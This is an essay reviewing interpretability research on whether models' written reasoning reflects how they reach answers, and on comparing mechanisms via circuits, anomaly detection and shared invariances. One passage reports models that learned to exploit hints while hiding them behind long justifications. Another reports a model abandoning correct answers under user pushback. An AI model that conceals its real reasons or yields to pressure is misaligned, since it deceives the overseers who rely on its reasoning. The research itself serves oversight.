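Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the steps and seeing whether the answer changes. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) took questions whose answers almost always included a particular item and inserted a hint against it into the model's reasoning. The share of answers containing the item fell by 73 to 92 percentage points, so the written reasoning did affect the output, at least in this setting.

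Jia and Mu found that an error in a model's written reasoning changes its answer more often on some tasks than on others. They took correct chains of thought from Gemma-2-9B, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and 40.9% on the harder reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the model usually reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

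Models that give their answer before their reasoning have low accuracy on GSM8K, which suggests that written reasoning helps models reach the right answer. But a model can ignore one bad step and redo the calculation in later steps, so it may need to write some reasoning without depending on any particular line.

The change may also be too small to matter. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, examined existing tests that alter one step of a chain of thought and judged that more than half of the altered chains gave the model little reason to change its answer. A model that keeps its answer in those cases may still be using its reasoning.

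A more awkward problem is that altering a step can change how the model uses it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it added three-digit numbers one digit at a time. When they changed a digit in one step, the next step changed to match only 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum from its reasoning, it copied the altered sum about half the time and gave the original one otherwise.

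Kang and colleagues then let the model continue freely after the change and sorted 60 of the results by hand. In 73.3%, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In 3.3%, it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In the other 23.3%, it reached the right answer in a way that looked more like justification. For example, given 252 + 500, where the 500 should have been 100, it subtracted 325 to reach the correct sum of 427. In some of these cases, it gave the right answer despite the faulty steps before it.

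Kang and colleagues tested whether these results mean that the model relies little on its written steps. They recorded how much the model attended to each earlier token while it solved ordinary problems, then forced it to use the same attention patterns on problems with an altered step. For one of the addition steps, the next result matched the altered number 73.3% of the time, up from 21.1% when the model could adjust its attention. Attention patterns taken from other altered problems gave only 14.7%, so freezing the attention wasn't enough to produce the effect.

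The model apparently used this step to calculate the next one under normal conditions, but relied on it less when the step contained an error. The experiment covers one simple task, and harder problems might offer fewer alternative routes to the answer. Still, the result is a good reason to be careful with any perturbation that the model can detect. MATCHA's insertions are often conspicuous, and in one printed example Qwen comments on a "typo" in the question. How a model handles a garbled question may be poor evidence of how it handles the original.

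### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

Faulty reasoning can still be faithful. A model might misread a program, decide on that basis that the program is unsafe, and be right only because the program has a different flaw. Its written reasoning would be wrong about the program but could still accurately describe how the model reached its verdict.

In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models reach the right verdict but give the wrong explanation in reports on software vulnerabilities. They gave ten models the code for 114 known vulnerabilities, before and after developers fixed it, and asked whether each version was vulnerable and what the root cause was. GPT-5 then compared each model's stated cause with one that human experts had checked. Its judgements matched people's about 95% of the time.

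The reasoning was wrong for 30.3% of the correct verdicts. Prompts that named the type of weakness lowered this figure from 34.6% to 26.1%. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function as vulnerable but blamed a harmless line and praised the one that contained the bug, so a developer who trusted the report would fix the wrong line.

However, the models were right in only 2,394 of 4,560 cases, or 52.5%. Half of the code samples were vulnerable, so guessing would have done almost as well. Many of the correct verdicts were probably lucky, and it isn't surprising for a lucky verdict to come with a bad explanation. For instance, when the prompt gave no hint about the weakness, Llama-3.1-8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable samples but identified the right cause in fewer than 10%.

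Lu and colleagues also tested whether models' explanations stay correct when the code is changed. They edited 100 small test programs by renaming variables, adding code that never runs and making other changes that kept each program's behaviour the same. Two people checked every edited program. The models' reasoning score, which counts a vulnerability as found only if the explanation is also right, fell by an average of 26.7 points out of 100. When the prompt named the type of weakness, the score fell by 14.5 points.

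These edits preserve meaning, but Lu and colleagues didn't require the model's verdict to stay the same. The score falls whether the verdict becomes wrong or only the explanation does, so we can't use it to tell how often a model kept the right verdict while its explanation became wrong, the failure MATCHA was designed to find.

*SARA* (Nguyen, Fleming and Le, 2026) tested models that judge whether a speech recording is fake and give written reasons. Background noise and other distortions reduced how well the reasons supported the verdict by 14.2% on average, but they also changed many of the verdicts. Small changes to the wording of the speech fooled the models more often, yet the reasons supported the verdict almost as well as before. A model can therefore give consistent reasons for a wrong verdict.

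### Different answers with the same reasoning

MATCHA tests for reasoning that changes while the answer stays the same. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, found what looks like the reverse. The study gave language models documents that contradicted facts they might have learned in training. In one version, the model answered a question and then saw a document with a different answer. In the other, it saw the document from the start and was told to rely on its own knowledge.

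In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's claim in one version and rejected it in the other. The study scored how similar the two pieces of reasoning were in meaning, on a measure where unrelated answers scored 0.14. Reasoning that led to opposite answers scored 0.784, only slightly below the 0.817 for reasoning that led to the same answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described Tsutomu Seki both times as an astronomer who discovered comets and taught guitar, but it accepted the document's claim that he was a politician in only one version.

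GPT-4o was an exception because when its answer changed, its reasoning also changed noticeably, from specific facts to statements that it didn't know. This is based on only 12 pairs, and most of the other models had even fewer.

The high similarity is less striking than it seems. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which kept differences in wording between the two versions from affecting the score. But the model had to choose between the document and its own knowledge, so those phrases may have been the best statement of its reasons. Measures of this kind also respond mostly to topic, so two texts about the same astronomer will score highly even if they draw opposite conclusions.

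*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) uses a different test to support the broader point that a model's written reasoning and its answer can disagree. When a user pushed back against correct answers from Qwen3-32B, the model eventually changed its answer on some questions. In about half of those cases, its reasoning still supported the correct answer when its stated answer first changed.

The reasoning can also leave out what caused the answer. The AI company Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a hint influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

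In another part of the study, Anthropic trained models by rewarding them for choosing the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most tests they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. Instead, they often wrote a long argument for the wrong answer. Someone comparing two such arguments would be comparing text about medicine or physics, even though the hint caused both answers.

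Anthropic acknowledges that these questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought. It may be harder for a model to hide its reasons when it needs the written steps to solve the problem, which fits what Jia and Mu found about difficult tasks.

Two chains of thought can differ without either being wrong, because there is usually more than one valid way to solve a problem. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote when they correctly answered the same question in different languages. The steps or their order differed in all 21 pairs of languages tested, though the overall meaning could remain very similar.

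### Results from newer models

The models that Jiang and colleagues attacked date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones make fewer serious mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write step-by-step solutions to 79 difficult physics questions. Language models checked all of the solutions, physicists checked most of them, and one of the researchers settled disagreements.

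Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step. Eight of these errors were in lines of thought that the model later repaired or abandoned, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors too small to affect the result. The other two solutions had a serious error in the argument for the answer. In one, about the effect of a mute on a violin, the model concluded that a resonance frequency would fall because an amplitude would fall. That doesn't follow, although the frequency does fall.

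*Reasoning Jury* (2026) found a similar pattern in contest mathematics. A panel of models examined solutions by nemotron-3-super, which got 80% of the problems right. The panel found an average of 0.17 fatal errors per solution when the answer was correct and 2.31 when it was wrong. Correct answers therefore sometimes come with badly flawed reasoning, but the reasoning behind them is usually sound.

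None of these solutions came from perturbed questions, so they don't show how the newer models would respond to an attack like MATCHA. They do suggest that a better test would let the model reason before it answers, have experts check the original reasoning, and count only errors in the steps that support the answer. By that standard, only 2 of the 154 physics solutions with correct answers had faulty reasoning without any attack, so a real increase under attack would be much easier to see.

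## How can we tell whether two inputs are handled by the same mechanism?

Attribution maps and written reasoning are indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer. Comparing what the network computes for each input is more direct, but we must first decide what counts as the same computation. For example, Model A scores every input by the larger of its two numbers, so two inputs can follow the same rule even if one's score comes from the first number and the other's from the second.

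For any two inputs, we could compare the algorithm (the steps the model follows), the parts of the network that carry it out, or the evidence in each input that determined the answer. Two inputs can match in one of these respects and differ in another, so we have to choose which one we mean before we can say whether a model "reasoned the same way" about both.

### One network, many explanations

Choosing a level may not be enough, because several explanations at that level can fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this, including:

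> Algorithm 1: (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
>
> Algorithm 2: (B AND NOT A) OR (A AND NOT B)

Each algorithm has two intermediate steps, which the table lists for every possible input.

| A, B | A OR B | NOT (A AND B) | B AND NOT A | A AND NOT B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues searched for neurons whose activations matched these intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the value of a step in the algorithm with its value for a different input, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether both gave the same output. Both algorithms passed perfectly. In total, the search found 159 ways to map one of them onto the network.

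The two algorithms differ in whether they treat (0, 1) and (1, 0) alike. In Algorithm 1, each of the two intermediate steps has the same value for both inputs. In Algorithm 2, a different step produces the 1 for each input. Both algorithms pass the intervention test as explanations of the network, so the test can't show whether the network treats the two inputs alike.

Méloux and colleagues also tried finding circuits first and then interpreting them. They tested every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. One circuit can therefore fit several algorithms, and one algorithm can fit several places in the network.

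As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates.

These networks are tiny and their tasks are very simple. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so there are few inputs that could expose a wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each. It's unclear how bad the problem is in a language model.

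They also point out that an explanation can be useful for predicting or controlling a network even if it isn't the only one. Uniqueness matters more when we compare two inputs, because explaining each input separately may give us two different explanations that fit both inputs equally well. We should therefore test each explanation on the other input before concluding that the model used different mechanisms.

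### One procedure, two reasons

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses the Fermat test as its main example. The test checks whether a number n is likely to be prime. It picks a random smaller number a, divides aⁿ by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes, and nearly every number that passes is prime.

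With a = 2, both 557 and 561 pass. 557 is prime, but 561 is 3 · 11 · 17 and passes because of a coincidence. For any odd prime p, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1, and the same is true if the exponent is any multiple of p − 1. For the primes 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and 560 is a multiple of all three:

> 560 = 2 · 280 = 10 · 56 = 16 · 35

So 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, 11 or 17, and therefore also when divided by 561. Doubling it gives 2⁵⁶¹, which leaves a remainder of 2, so 561 passes. It passes for every other choice of a as well. Mathematicians call composite numbers with this property Carmichael numbers.

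The Fermat test follows the same procedure for 557 and 561, so comparing its algorithm or components on the two inputs would reveal no difference in mechanism, even though the procedure gives its answer for a different reason in each case.

The Rabin–Miller test is stronger and can separate these cases. It starts from the fact that 2^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, then keeps halving the exponent. If n is prime, the first remainder other than 1 must be n − 1. 557 passes because 2²⁷⁸ leaves 556. For 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so 561 can't be prime.

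ARC asks whether, when two clearly different mechanisms can produce the same output, there is always an efficient way to tell which one did. ARC knew of no counterexample, but guessed that there was only about a 20% chance that some precise version of this claim is both true and strong enough for its purposes. The claim is very broad, and counterexamples are hard to look for because nobody has a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms".

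A way to separate two mechanisms may be hard to find even if one exists. ARC notes that nobody knew how to extend the Fermat test to exclude Carmichael numbers until the 1970s. A neural network might likewise learn something like the Fermat test without learning anything that separates primes from Carmichael numbers. If there were no efficient way to separate them, even a full understanding of the network wouldn't provide one.

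### Detecting unusual reasons

ARC is interested in this question because of a safety problem. A model that predicts what a vault's security cameras will show might predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have replaced it with a fake. The predicted picture is the same in both cases, but the owner cares a great deal about whether the diamond has been stolen.

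ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a way to tell these cases apart. We first explain why the model produces this output on a set of trusted examples, where the diamond really stayed in the vault. When a new input gets the same output, we check whether that explanation still applies. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, whether or not the inputs themselves look unusual.

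One of ARC's suggested test cases closely resembles Model A. A language model asked whether at least one of two statements is true might output "yes" because it classifies the first as true or because it classifies the second as true. If the model relied on the first statement in every trusted example, a "yes" based on the second would be anomalous. If the trusted examples include both kinds of "yes", neither kind would be anomalous.

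Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, tested the idea on models with two known ways of answering. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name like "Bob". They gave each anomaly detector easy questions with Alice-type names as trusted examples, then tested whether it could pick out the Bob-type prompts among harder questions with names that weren't in the trusted set.

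The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so some pairs of prompts should get the same answer by different rules. The table separates questions on which the two rules agree from those on which they disagree. The scores are AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random Bob-type prompt as more unusual than a random Alice-type one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

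| Detector | Mistral: agree | Mistral: disagree | Llama: agree | Llama: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of activations from the trusted average | 0.828 | 0.790 | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Isolation of activations from their neighbours | 0.841 | 0.807 | 0.763 | 0.768 |
| Unusual effects of attention heads on the answer | 0.844 | 0.840 | 0.747 | 0.718 |
| "Quantum entropy", which also uses unlabelled test data | 0.926 | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.766 |

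The detectors did about as well when the answers should match as when they should differ, so they must have been picking up something other than the answer. But it might not have been the rule, because the models had also learned to distinguish Alice-type names from Bob-type names, and a detector could pick up that distinction without detecting how the model worked out its answer. Detection was usually easier when Johnston and colleagues used only one name of each type, which suggests that the names did help.

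The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On arithmetic, the best detector for each task scored 0.976 or higher on both models. On questions about city populations, the average across detectors was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, no better than guessing. Llama had learned to answer those questions in two different ways, but the detectors missed the difference.

Detectors based on activations mostly made the same distinctions as one another, while those based on the estimated effects of attention heads sometimes made different ones. When Mistral judged whether one sentence follows from another, the detector based on isolated activations scored 0.513 across all layers, while the same method applied to the effects of attention heads scored 0.957. It therefore seems worth checking how activations affect the answer, as well as how unusual they are.

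### A circuit can fit the average and miss the exception

An obvious test is to compare the circuits for the two inputs, but researchers usually extract a circuit by averaging over many inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that this averaging can mix several mechanisms into one circuit.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst. They kept the connections in a circuit and replaced every other connection's signal with one from a different input. They then measured how far the output moved from the full model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For each circuit, they tried a million pairs of inputs.

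The best known of these circuits performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to", the model should answer "Mary". The average divergence was 5.15, but the largest was 14.64, and many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active when romantic objects appear.

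The circuit for completing descriptions of Python functions also failed on ordinary inputs. The circuit for choosing a later year performed much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the full model's.

The test may have caused part of the divergence, because it deliberately mixed signals from unrelated sentences. In seven of the ten worst cases for the Python circuit, the replacement signals came from the same input, and the circuit tended to predict a word from that input. Still, if a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on one sentence but not on another, we shouldn't assume that it explains both.

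### Grouping inputs by their circuits

Instead of fitting one circuit to a whole task, researchers can extract a circuit for each group of inputs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, did this for addition in Gemma-2-2B. Sun divided the problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and gave every connection e in the network an importance score:

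> c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)]

L measures the model's performance. These scores form what Sun calls a soft circuit, which keeps every connection and records how much each one matters. Sun compared two soft circuits by ranking the connections in each by importance and calculating the correlation between the rankings. Two circuits count as equivalent if the correlation reaches a threshold α.

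With α = 0.6, the groups formed roughly five families. For example, problems with a longer first number fell into a different family from those with a longer second number. With α = 0.4, all 64 groups belonged to one family, and as α approached 1, every group became its own family. The number of mechanisms therefore depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same.

This kind of equivalence also isn't transitive. Circuit X can be equivalent to Y, and Y to Z, even if the pair X and Z falls below the threshold. Two groups can then end up in the same family only because a chain of intermediate cases connects them.

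Some independent evidence suggests that the families reflect a real difference. Gemma's accuracy sometimes changed by more than 20% when the longer number came second instead of first, although the sum is the same. Sun argues that the model hasn't fully learned that a + b equals b + a. But a single mechanism could also produce this difference in accuracy if it handled one order less reliably.

Another test is whether a circuit extracted from one group of inputs also works on another. If it does, the two groups may share a mechanism even if their own circuits look different. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for problems with three operands also worked on problems with two, but the circuit for two operands didn't work on problems with three. The three-operand problems may use the same mechanism plus something extra.

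### Different circuits, same behaviour

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences between circuits reflect differences in computation. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should answer "D". The rule is always the same, but they drew the words from four bands based on how common each word was in the model's training data. A fifth set mixed words from all four bands.

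They extracted circuits with ACDC, a method that removes a connection if doing so barely changes the output. They ran it three times on fresh data for every combination of the five sets and five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

Most of the apparent difference between circuits from different bands was variation between runs. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, measured as the number of shared connections divided by the number found in either circuit. The overlap between two circuits from the same band was only slightly higher, at 0.385.

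Bayat Makou and colleagues then started with the connections found in all five sets and added those found only in one band. If the added connections were specialised, they should help mainly on words from that band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, or 97% as much. In the smallest model, the figure was 81%. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five sets alone recovered almost all of the full circuits' performance.

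The small advantage on the original band mostly disappeared with other methods of removing connections, but some of those methods damaged the models so badly that little accuracy was left to compare.

Full circuits didn't transfer equally well in both directions. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. That explanation seems plausible, and the pattern didn't recur on a second task, subject–verb agreement, but a gap of 20 points is too large to call the circuits "interchangeable".

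They also swapped activations between prompts from different bands and checked whether the answer followed the swap. In the four larger models, it did at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as for swaps within a band. These figures are for the layer where swapping worked best, usually near the end of the network. The model may already have found the answer by then, so the result is better evidence of how it stores the answer than of how it found it.

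A method that finds no difference might be insensitive, so the researchers built a case with a known difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the prompt's first token. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt's contents and recall a memorised answer. In six models, removing the attention heads from the later layers damaged only the copying, while removing the other main components (the MLPs) from those layers damaged only the recall. For these models, the circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated runs on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

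This makes the main result more convincing, though the two rules differed far more than subtle variants of one mechanism would. The circuits also show only which components are connected. As Bayat Makou and colleagues note, a model could still process rare and common words differently at particular positions in the text or through different features inside one component.

The one real difference between rare and common words was that the models settled on their final answer later for rare words, after 78% to 90% of their layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones. The models appear to use the same mechanism for both, with rare words taking more layers.

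### Following a change through the layers

If two versions of a question lead to the same answer, we can also ask where their processing separates and whether it converges again. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed the characters' names in 341 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and reformatted the numbers in another 336, for example by replacing "$5" with "5 dollars". These changes preserve the meaning, yet each model got the original right and the new version wrong for between 28.8% and 45.1% of the pairs. They call these pairs flipped.

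They examined the models' internals with the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into a prediction as if that layer were the last. They recorded the first layer at which the most likely token differed between the two versions. For 60 flipped pairs per model, they also copied activations from the original question into the altered one, one layer at a time, to see whether this restored the right answer.

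| Model | Layers | First difference, flipped pairs | First difference, other pairs | Right answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 9.1 | 11.6 | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 13.0 | 14.7 | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 0 of 60 |

The flipped pairs separated about two layers earlier on average. But many of the other pairs also separated partway through, so a model can process two inputs differently without the pair counting as flipped. The two groups overlap so heavily that if we used the layer where each pair first separated to predict which of two pairs had flipped, we would be right only 54% to 61% of the time.

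The differences between the two predictions mostly stayed small in pairs that didn't flip, but grew in pairs that did. For Mistral, the average difference in flipped pairs was about 1.7 times as large as in the others at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer. The last-layer figure is less informative than it looks, because that layer gives the model's actual prediction, and Han and colleagues selected the flipped pairs for their changed answers. The earlier layers are better evidence that something already differed before the final prediction.

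The comparison group is also imperfect. Han and colleagues count a pair as flipped only if the model's original answer was right, so the comparison group includes questions that the model got wrong at first, even if its answer then changed. A cleaner test would limit that group to pairs where the model gave the same answer both times.

The copying experiment suggests that Llama's errors often pass through a single layer where we can correct them, while Mistral's and Qwen's usually don't. But although copying in the original activations fixed none of Qwen's 60 errors, switching off one MLP layer fixed 29. Each error had 28 chances to be fixed this way, one per layer, so some fixes may have come from disturbing a fragile answer rather than removing the cause of the mistake.

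### The same problem in two languages

Translation changes almost every word of a problem while keeping its answer. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) gave five small language models the same mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202.

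Researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to describe each activation with up to 128 active features. They then had the model solve the same problem in two languages and counted the features that were active in both. To test whether the shared features did the same job in each language, they inserted each feature's strength from one language into the model's activations in the other and measured how much the prediction at the end of the reasoning changed.

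They also trained a second set of SAEs with an extra incentive to use similar features for the same problem in every language. This made the features more similar across languages at nearly every layer of every model. If similar features did the same job, swaps should also have become less disruptive. The last column of the table shows how often they did, measured per shared feature.

| Model | Features shared between languages (ordinary SAE) | Layers where swaps became less disruptive |
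|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |

Swaps became less disruptive at only 39 of the 78 layers. Similarity scores rose most in Llama, but swaps became less disruptive at fewer than half of its layers. Bogdanov and Huang conclude that similar representations aren't necessarily interchangeable.

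In Gemma, different languages shared about 90% of their features, but using the ordinary SAE to swap those features changed the most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. In one check, swapping in features from a different problem caused no more disruption than swapping in features from the same problem, so much of what the languages share may have little to do with the particular problem. In most other checks, features from the same problem caused less disruption, so at least some shared features carry information about the problem.

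A disruptive feature swap doesn't prove that the model reasoned differently. The next token depends on the language as well as the mathematics, so a feature from a German solution could disturb an English sentence without affecting the calculation. The most consistently shared features also tended to mark punctuation or the phrase that introduces the answer, rather than intermediate steps in the calculation.

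The experiment also lacks a useful baseline, because each model solved each problem only once per language. Two English solutions to the same problem might differ as much as an English and a German one.

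## Do two networks ignore the same changes to an input?

Two networks are hard to compare part by part because a unit in one has no obvious counterpart in the other. Even two copies of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, can store the same information in different units. We can instead compare which changes to an input the networks ignore. We find a change that leaves one network's representation the same, then check whether it also leaves the other network's representation the same.

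A network's representation is invariant to a change in the input if the change doesn't alter the representation. Classifiers need many invariances, since a photo of a dog should get the same label in dimmer light. But if two networks are invariant to different changes, this suggests they rely on different features.

Model A, for example, represents its two inputs by the larger one. Suppose Model B keeps both numbers but sorts them, largest first, and also answers "yes" when the larger is at least 0.5. The two models agree on every input, but their representations respond differently to changes:

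| Input | Model A's representation | Model B's representation |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.7) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.7) |
| (0.7, 0.8) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.7) |
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.1) |

Model A ignores every change that Model B ignores, such as swapping the two inputs. The reverse isn't true, because lowering the smaller number changes Model B's representation but not Model A's. So any measure of shared invariance must specify which model's invariances it tests in the other.

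### Measuring shared invariance

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, introduced a score called STIR (Similarity Through Inverted Representations). It uses a reference network m₁ to make altered images and a target network m₂ to test them. An altered image x′ counts as identically represented to the original x if the reference network's representation barely moves:

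> ‖m₁(x′) − m₁(x)‖ / ‖m₁(x)‖ ≤ δ

Here δ is a small tolerance. To find such an image, they use representation inversion. They start with random pixels, measure how far the reference network's representation is from the one it gives the original photograph, and use gradient descent to shrink that distance:

> x′ ← x′ − α · ∇‖m₁(x′) − m₁(x)‖

The search changes only the pixels, not the network's weights, and α sets the size of each step. The resulting image, called a model metamer, can look nothing like the original but produces nearly the same representation. Unlike an explanation attack, this search doesn't limit how much the image can change, but matching the representation should also preserve the reference network's prediction.

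Nanda and colleagues then give the target network a batch of originals X and the matching batch of altered images X′, and compare its two sets of representations:

> STIR(m₂ | m₁) = average of CKA(m₂(X), m₂(X′)) over several batches

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a standard measure of how similar two sets of representations are. For each set, we measure the similarity between every pair of images' representations with a dot product, put the results in a table, and centre the table so that each row and column averages zero. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It can compare networks with different numbers of units because both tables have one row and one column per image.

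Researchers usually apply CKA to two networks' representations of the same photographs. Nanda and colleagues object that this can't measure shared invariance, because it doesn't measure how the representations respond when an input changes. CKA also gives the same score whichever network comes first, but one network can share another's invariances without the reverse being true. For example, a network that gave every input the same representation would share all of a second network's invariances, but the second wouldn't share all of the first's.

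STIR can miss a network's response to a change because it uses CKA, which ignores rotations and uniform scaling. Ignoring these makes sense when comparing two networks, but less sense when comparing one network's responses before and after a change. If altering the images halved every value in the target network's representations, STIR would still be 1, even though the network had clearly responded to the change.

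### Similar representations with different invariances

The main comparison used pairs of ResNet18 networks trained on the ten image classes of CIFAR-10. When both networks in a pair were trained the same way, they differed only in their random starting weights. The representations came from the layer just before the classifier. The last column of the table shows how often the two networks gave an altered image the same class.

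| Reference network | Target network | CKA on ordinary images | STIR | Same prediction on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.967 | 0.562–0.605 | 34.7–52.1% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 0.937 | 0.934–0.939 | 89.1–90.1% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 0.536 | 0.405 | 14.0% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 0.536 | 0.509 | 55.5% |

The two ordinary networks are slightly more alike than the two adversarially trained ones when measured by CKA, but much less alike when measured by STIR. The networks' predictions support STIR here, and they don't depend on how CKA treats scaling. An ordinary network in the same paper classified 95.0% of normal images correctly, so two such networks must agree on at least 90% of them. On the altered images, they agreed only about a third to a half of the time.

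In the mixed pair, agreement depended on which network served as the reference. When it was the ordinary network, the adversarially trained one agreed with it on 14.0% of the altered images, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. When the roles were reversed, agreement was 55.5%. Nanda and colleagues suggest that ordinary training leaves a network with "bad" invariances that adversarial training removes. Images built from those invariances are recognizable only to a network that has them.

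Ordinary networks shared fewer invariances in later layers than in earlier ones, while adversarially trained networks shared about the same number throughout. So the ordinary networks seem to process an image in similar ways at first and then diverge.

Robustness doesn't guarantee shared invariances, however. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks with three adversarial training methods, AT, TRADES and MART. The networks were about equally accurate, both on clean images and under attack, but pairs trained by different methods mostly scored only about 0.5 on STIR. Scores were much higher for another architecture, VGG16.

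### Choosing inputs that separate two networks

Representation inversion finds one of the many images that the reference network represents in the same way, without considering the target network. We can instead search for the image that separates the two networks most:

> L = ‖m₁(x′) − m₁(x)‖ − ‖m₂(x′) − m₂(x)‖

Minimising L keeps the reference network's representation close to the original while pushing the target network's away. With images chosen this way, STIR fell to between 0.05 and 0.10 for every pair. The adversarially trained pair scored 0.078 and 0.096, hardly better than the ordinary pair's 0.064 and 0.085.

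Nanda and colleagues therefore set this worst case aside as too pessimistic for comparing models. If every pair scores close to zero, the scores don't show which pairs are more alike. A low value of L in the search also doesn't guarantee that the reference network still represents the two images identically, because a large shift in the target network can outweigh a moderate shift in the reference network.

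The argument for using the worst case comes from research on human vision. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) starts from the problem that "distinct scientific theories can make similar predictions". If two models of vision label every ordinary image alike, no experiment with ordinary images can show which is closer to human vision. Golan and colleagues therefore made images that two models confidently put in different classes. A person can agree with at most one of the two models about such an image.

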